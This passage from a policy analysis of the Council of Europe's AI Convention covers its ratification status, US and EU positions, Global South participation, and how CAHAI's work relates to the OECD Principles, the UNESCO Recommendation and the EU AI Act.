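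None of the five has ratified the Convention. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, so it is not in force, although some websites state that it is. The EU's ratification counts towards the total of five but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member state.

The EU's approach makes the threshold harder to reach. The Commission proposed that only the Union should become a party, and no EU country appears separately in the treaty register. If that continues, 27 of the organisation's 46 members cannot help to meet the requirement. The three ratifications must come from the other 19, of which 15 have signed:

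- Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Georgia
- Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro and North Macedonia
- Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom

The remaining ratification could come from this group or from a non-European signatory such as Japan. The treaty would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which would be 1 April 2027 if the fifth ratification came in December 2026.

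The Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each EU country. It will propose letting EU countries join the treaty alongside the EU only if the other parties refuse. Countries that join this way cannot help the treaty enter into force, because the parties will settle the voting rules only afterwards. If only four other parties had joined by then, with one vote each, the EU would have 27 of the 31 votes, which could make the Conference look largely European.

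Slow ratification does not by itself mean failure. The Budapest Convention entered into force in July 2004, about 31 months after it opened for signature in November 2001, and the United States did not ratify it until 2006. The AI treaty would take about as long if it entered into force in April 2027, but the United States is far less likely to support it.

### The United States since January 2025

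The Biden administration signed the Convention four months before the Trump administration took office. The new administration rescinded the executive order that had guided the American position on companies, but the register shows no withdrawal of the American signature. Hoxtell judged ratification under President Trump "highly unlikely", citing a government official who had taken part in the talks.

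In February 2026 the United States also voted against a UN scientific panel on the effects of AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 (AP, 2026). The panel will assess evidence and cannot regulate anyone, so the vote is only indirect evidence of the administration's views on a human rights treaty. But it suggests that the administration's objections go well beyond the clause on companies.

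The negotiators therefore made their largest concession to a government that may never be bound by the treaty. The concession could still be useful if it leads Canada, Japan or the United Kingdom to ratify. It also keeps ratification possible for a later American administration, but the other parties would have to accept the weaker text in the meantime.

### Who was missing

The global treaty CAHAI envisaged mostly involved rich democracies. Its observers included only one Latin American country, Mexico, and no African countries. China, India and Russia did not take part in the treaty negotiations. Hoxtell sees a "legitimacy gap" in the limited representation of the Global South.

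Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, examine the participation of countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have experienced economic and social marginalisation. They count five such countries in the treaty talks: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. None had signed the treaty by July 2025, but Uruguay signed that September. Okolo and Raji argue that inclusion should mean helping to develop rules from the start, rather than attending from the sidelines or signing a finished text.

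By that standard, CAHAI did worse than CAI. Four of the five Latin American states joined the process only after CAHAI had decided on the form of the treaty and listed its main elements. They could comment on the drafts but had missed the stage when governments decided what the treaty was for.

It is harder to show that wider participation would have changed the content. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's 2024 AI strategy treats environmental damage as a major risk, alongside threats to African values and indigenous knowledge. The negotiators had considered environmental protection, which was in the Zero Draft, before dropping it. If more African governments had taken part, they might have defended it or joined those asking for fewer obligations.

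CAI later tried to widen the treaty's appeal. Hoxtell reports that the committee concentrated on Latin America and Africa, and that Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana, Cameroon and South Korea expressed interest in becoming observers. None of these countries helped negotiate the treaty, so they cannot join until it is in force. For now, the treaty's expansion in Africa, Asia and Latin America depends largely on whether three European countries outside the EU ratify it.

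## CAHAI beside the OECD Principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the EU AI Act

Governments already use three other international texts on AI from the same period, while the Convention still needs ratifications. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, four months before the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, a week before CAHAI's last plenary. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021, between CAHAI's two main papers.

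| | Date | States involved | Legal force | Addressed to | How compliance is checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles | May 2019; revised November 2023 and May 2024 | 38 OECD members and eight others | Non-binding | Governments | The OECD monitors progress; no penalties |
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | 193 | Non-binding | Governments, with ethical guidance for companies and others | States report to UNESCO; no penalties |
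| EU AI Act | Proposed April 2021; in force since August 2024, applying in stages | 27 EU countries | Binding | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | National authorities and the Commission can impose fines and restrict sales |
| CAHAI's project | 2019–2021; Convention opened for signature September 2024 | 47 member states and six observer states in CAHAI | Binding on parties once in force | States | National oversight bodies; reports to the Conference of the Parties |

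Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* that governments make a political commitment when they endorse an OECD or UNESCO recommendation, while an EU regulation binds companies directly without any national law. CAHAI wanted a treaty that would bind states more firmly than the OECD and UNESCO texts and reach more countries than the AI Act. It argued in the Feasibility Study that a binding instrument would make the Council of Europe's work unique among international initiatives.

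### The definition of AI came from the OECD

The Convention's clearest borrowing from the OECD is its definition of an AI system. Article 2 covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The wording is almost identical to the definition the OECD adopted on 8 November 2023, and the Convention's explanatory report names the OECD as the source. The European Commission notes that the AI Act's definition also comes from the OECD's. The OECD's 2023 revision added "content" to the list of outputs, which made it clearer that the definition covers systems that generate text and images.

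CAHAI could not have chosen this wording, because it had held its last meeting two years earlier. Its Feasibility Study compared definitions from the OECD, UNESCO and the Commission's expert group and found no consensus. CAHAI's members disagreed about how much of a definition they needed, but they agreed that the law should not depend on the technique behind a system. They also wanted to avoid a definition so technical that it would soon be obsolete, or so vague that countries would apply it differently.

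CAHAI recommended in the Possible Elements that the treaty's definitions be as compatible as possible with those in other AI instruments. CAI did not immediately follow this recommendation. Its draft from early 2023 still used its own definition of AI, based on functions that would normally require human intelligence. The OECD's definition had a practical advantage because every CAHAI observer state except the Holy See belonged to the OECD and had therefore already accepted it.

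There is little sign that CAHAI influenced the OECD Principles in turn. The 2019 version, which predates CAHAI, already called for respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, the Council of Europe's three areas of work. In 2024 the OECD gave one of the principles a new heading that refers to all three.

### UNESCO had more members and broader principles

The UNESCO Recommendation and CAHAI's papers share many principles, including human dignity, non-discrimination, privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability. UNESCO went further into education, culture and the environment. On the environment, CAHAI's Possible Elements only asked negotiators to consider sustainability "in a suitable manner". CAHAI paid more attention to democracy, and its Feasibility Study noted that UNESCO's draft did not focus on the challenges AI poses to democracy.

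UNESCO's Recommendation also opposes using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, whereas CAHAI proposed a procedure for banning such systems and left the decision for later. Governments could accept UNESCO's stronger wording more easily because it created no legal duty.

The 193 states that adopted the UNESCO Recommendation included China, India and Russia, none of which negotiated the Convention. The United States and Israel had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and were not members at the time of adoption, so the Recommendation was not quite the consensus among all recognised countries that Golpayegani and colleagues describe. Both had seats in CAHAI. The Council of Europe's process was much smaller, but it included the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies.

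CAHAI followed UNESCO's work closely. It cited UNESCO's 2019 preliminary study, quoted the definition of AI from the September 2020 draft Recommendation and heard an update from UNESCO at its second plenary. The Possible Elements recommended that the treaty take account of UNESCO's standards, but neither of CAHAI's main papers identifies a provision taken from UNESCO. CAHAI is unlikely to have shaped UNESCO's main principles, because UNESCO had published its first draft three months before CAHAI finished the Feasibility Study.

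### Testing the EU's influence by the order of the texts

CAHAI's papers have more in common with the AI Act, so it is harder to tell who influenced whom. The Commission had outlined its plans in a White Paper in February 2020, and CAHAI knew that a legislative proposal was due in early 2021. The Feasibility Study came before the published proposal, so only ideas that appear solely in the Possible Elements could have come from it.

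| Idea | Feasibility Study (December 2020) | AI Act proposal (April 2021) | Possible Elements (December 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules scaled to risk | Yes, without named classes | Unacceptable, high, and low or minimal risk | Unacceptable, high and low risk, as examples |
| Prohibited uses | Possible bans; examples are mass surveillance, social scoring and covert manipulation | Bans on some manipulation, social scoring by public authorities and some live biometric identification by police | Possible bans; examples are some biometric systems and social scoring |
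| Main roles | Developers and deployers | Providers and users | AI providers and AI users |
| Regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate human rights impact assessment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Individual right to human review | Yes | No | Yes, in the public sector |

Only the named risk classes and the new names for the roles first appear in CAHAI's work after the Commission's proposal. The roles are better evidence of borrowing, because CAHAI changed what "user" meant as well as which terms it used. In the Feasibility Study, "users" often meant members of the public, who should be able to ask a human for help. The Possible Elements distinguished "AI users" from the members of society whom a system might harm. This matches the Commission's proposal, in which a user was normally an organisation operating an AI system. The EU later renamed these organisations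 "deployers", the term CAHAI had originally used.

The evidence on risk classes is weaker. CAHAI's three labels closely match the Commission's, and "unacceptable risk" probably came from the proposal. But the White Paper had already separated high-risk AI from the rest. CAHAI had also approved a questionnaire that graded systems by impact and probability two months before the proposal appeared, so it could have developed risk classes without the Commission's example. Negotiators later dropped these classes from the treaty.

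CAHAI's work covered prohibited uses and sandboxes before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but both ideas already had roots in the EU, so the Commission may not have taken them from CAHAI. To support its argument for international red lines, the Feasibility Study cites a paper by Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who had chaired the Commission's expert group on AI, and Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group's work. The study's definition of a sandbox repeats, almost word for word, one that EU governments had adopted a month earlier.

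CAHAI may have influenced the EU on two other points. It observed in 2020 that the White Paper did not explicitly address AI's effects on democracy and the rule of law, and the final AI Act includes protecting both among its aims. The final Act also requires some organisations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. This duty was not in the proposal and resembles CAHAI's impact assessment, but it also has an earlier EU source, since the Commission's expert group recommended such assessments in 2019.

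The order of the texts can therefore rule out some routes of influence, but it cannot prove that one body copied another. Publication dates do not show when people first discussed an idea. Every EU government had a seat in CAHAI, and EU representatives briefed the committee, so ideas could pass between the EU and the Council of Europe before either published them. The Possible Elements does not mention the AI Act, but it recommends consistency with "existing and upcoming" EU rules, which gave its drafters a reason to use the Commission's terms.

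### How the AI Act shaped the treaty talks

Each EU country could speak for itself in CAHAI, but in the treaty negotiations the Commission spoke for the EU on matters that the AI Act would cover. EU governments authorised it to negotiate in November 2022, two months after CAI had first read the Zero Draft. The mandate required the treaty to be compatible with EU law and with the AI Act, which was still under negotiation. EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the Act only in December 2023, three months before CAI's final plenary.

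The finished texts have the same main exclusions: national security, defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. The Commission wanted consistency, which helps to explain the exclusion of national security, but CAHAI had already ruled out defence.

Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue in *The Brussels side-effect* (2024) that the AI Act can reduce the global reach of EU policy. Their title plays on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules. The treaty talks offer some support for their argument, because the EU's reliance on its own law weakened its opposition to the American position on private companies.

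It is also uncertain how far the AI Act will spread beyond the EU without a treaty. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) review the debate in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Sceptics argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and provide the full EU documentation only to European customers. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so the code would be a global baseline for companies that sign it. If the sceptics are right, the EU has more reason to use treaties to spread its approach.

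### The EU's approval and its declaration

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join the Convention. It argued that the treaty and the AI Act overlapped so much that the EU had exclusive competence, meaning that only the EU, not its member countries, could join. It chose the EU's power to regulate the internal market as the legal basis, which is also the main basis of the AI Act.

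The European Parliament consented to the Convention on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. When the EU ratified the Convention that May, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. The declaration, available in full in the Dutch Treaty Database, covers companies that market, make available or use AI systems in the EU.

The EU's promise is narrower than Norway's in one respect, because the EU said it would apply the chapters "through the implementation of" the AI Act, adding that other EU laws may contribute. The declaration therefore relies on existing EU law to fulfil the treaty and promises no new rules for companies.

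### Does the Convention add anything for EU countries?

The European Commission sees the Convention mainly as an opportunity to promote trustworthy AI outside the EU. It says the AI Act and other EU laws already largely cover the Convention's principles and obligations, often in more detail. The Commission had a legal reason to stress this overlap, because its claim to exclusive competence depended on it.

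In October 2022, the European Data Protection Supervisor described the future treaty as an opportunity to complement the AI Act by strengthening the protection of fundamental rights. It later criticized the finished text as "largely declarative", which suggests that the negotiators had missed much of that opportunity. The European Parliament was more positive, and its summary of the vote links the Convention to protecting children from manipulative design and unsafe chatbots. That reading is generous, since the Convention contains no rules on chatbots for children. Article 18 requires parties only to take due account of children's needs and vulnerabilities.

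The treaty could still make a difference in three situations. One is where the AI Act has gaps, as with the private company that uses AI to rank job applicants. The Act treats such a system as high-risk, so its provider must manage risks to fundamental rights. But the separate duty to assess the impact on those rights applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, so most private employers do not have to make the assessment. Article 16 of the Convention has no such list, so other parties could ask how the EU ensures that someone considers the effects of each employer's use of the system.

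Delays to the AI Act could also leave the EU with a treaty duty to assess risks before one of the main rules for carrying it out applies. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights will apply from 2 December 2027. The Convention could enter into force as early as April 2027, about eight months earlier.

The Convention could limit later attempts to weaken the AI Act. International agreements that the EU has joined bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU legislation. If the EU repealed part of the Act, it would have to meet its treaty obligations in another way. This safeguard is modest, because the treaty's general wording would leave the EU plenty of room to do so.

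The AI Act matters far more than the Convention to the companies that develop the most capable models. It has specific rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission is already using it to question OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Convention has no equivalent. Schwab and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, and found that only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Joining the Convention would not require the other nineteen to do the same.

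### Coordination without a common plan

CAHAI tried to coordinate with other organisations. At its second plenary, in July 2020, it heard updates from the EU and its Fundamental Rights Agency, the OECD, UNESCO and a UN panel on digital cooperation, according to the Feasibility Study. In September 2021 the Council of Europe, the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO and four other organisations launched GlobalPolicy.AI, a website that collects information about their work on AI. These arrangements helped the organisations keep track of one another's plans but gave them no way to settle differences between their texts.

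Golpayegani and colleagues analysed thirteen AI documents that international bodies published between 2018 and 2025. They used software to detect recurring topics, and a legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand. The OECD, G20 and UN texts covered many of the same topics. The Council of Europe and UNESCO texts differed from them, partly because they, like the EU documents, gave more attention to vulnerable groups. The researchers found that organisations used terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" to express different values, and concluded that limited coordination was hindering the response to risks to fundamental rights.

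The study's sample limits what it can show about CAHAI's influence. Eight of the thirteen documents came from EU bodies, and the only Council of Europe text was the Convention, so the study compares the final treaty with other organisations' work and leaves out CAHAI's own proposals. It is more useful for comparing the finished texts than for explaining how their differences arose. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researcher coded the Convention by hand, because the description of the method lists a UN report instead.
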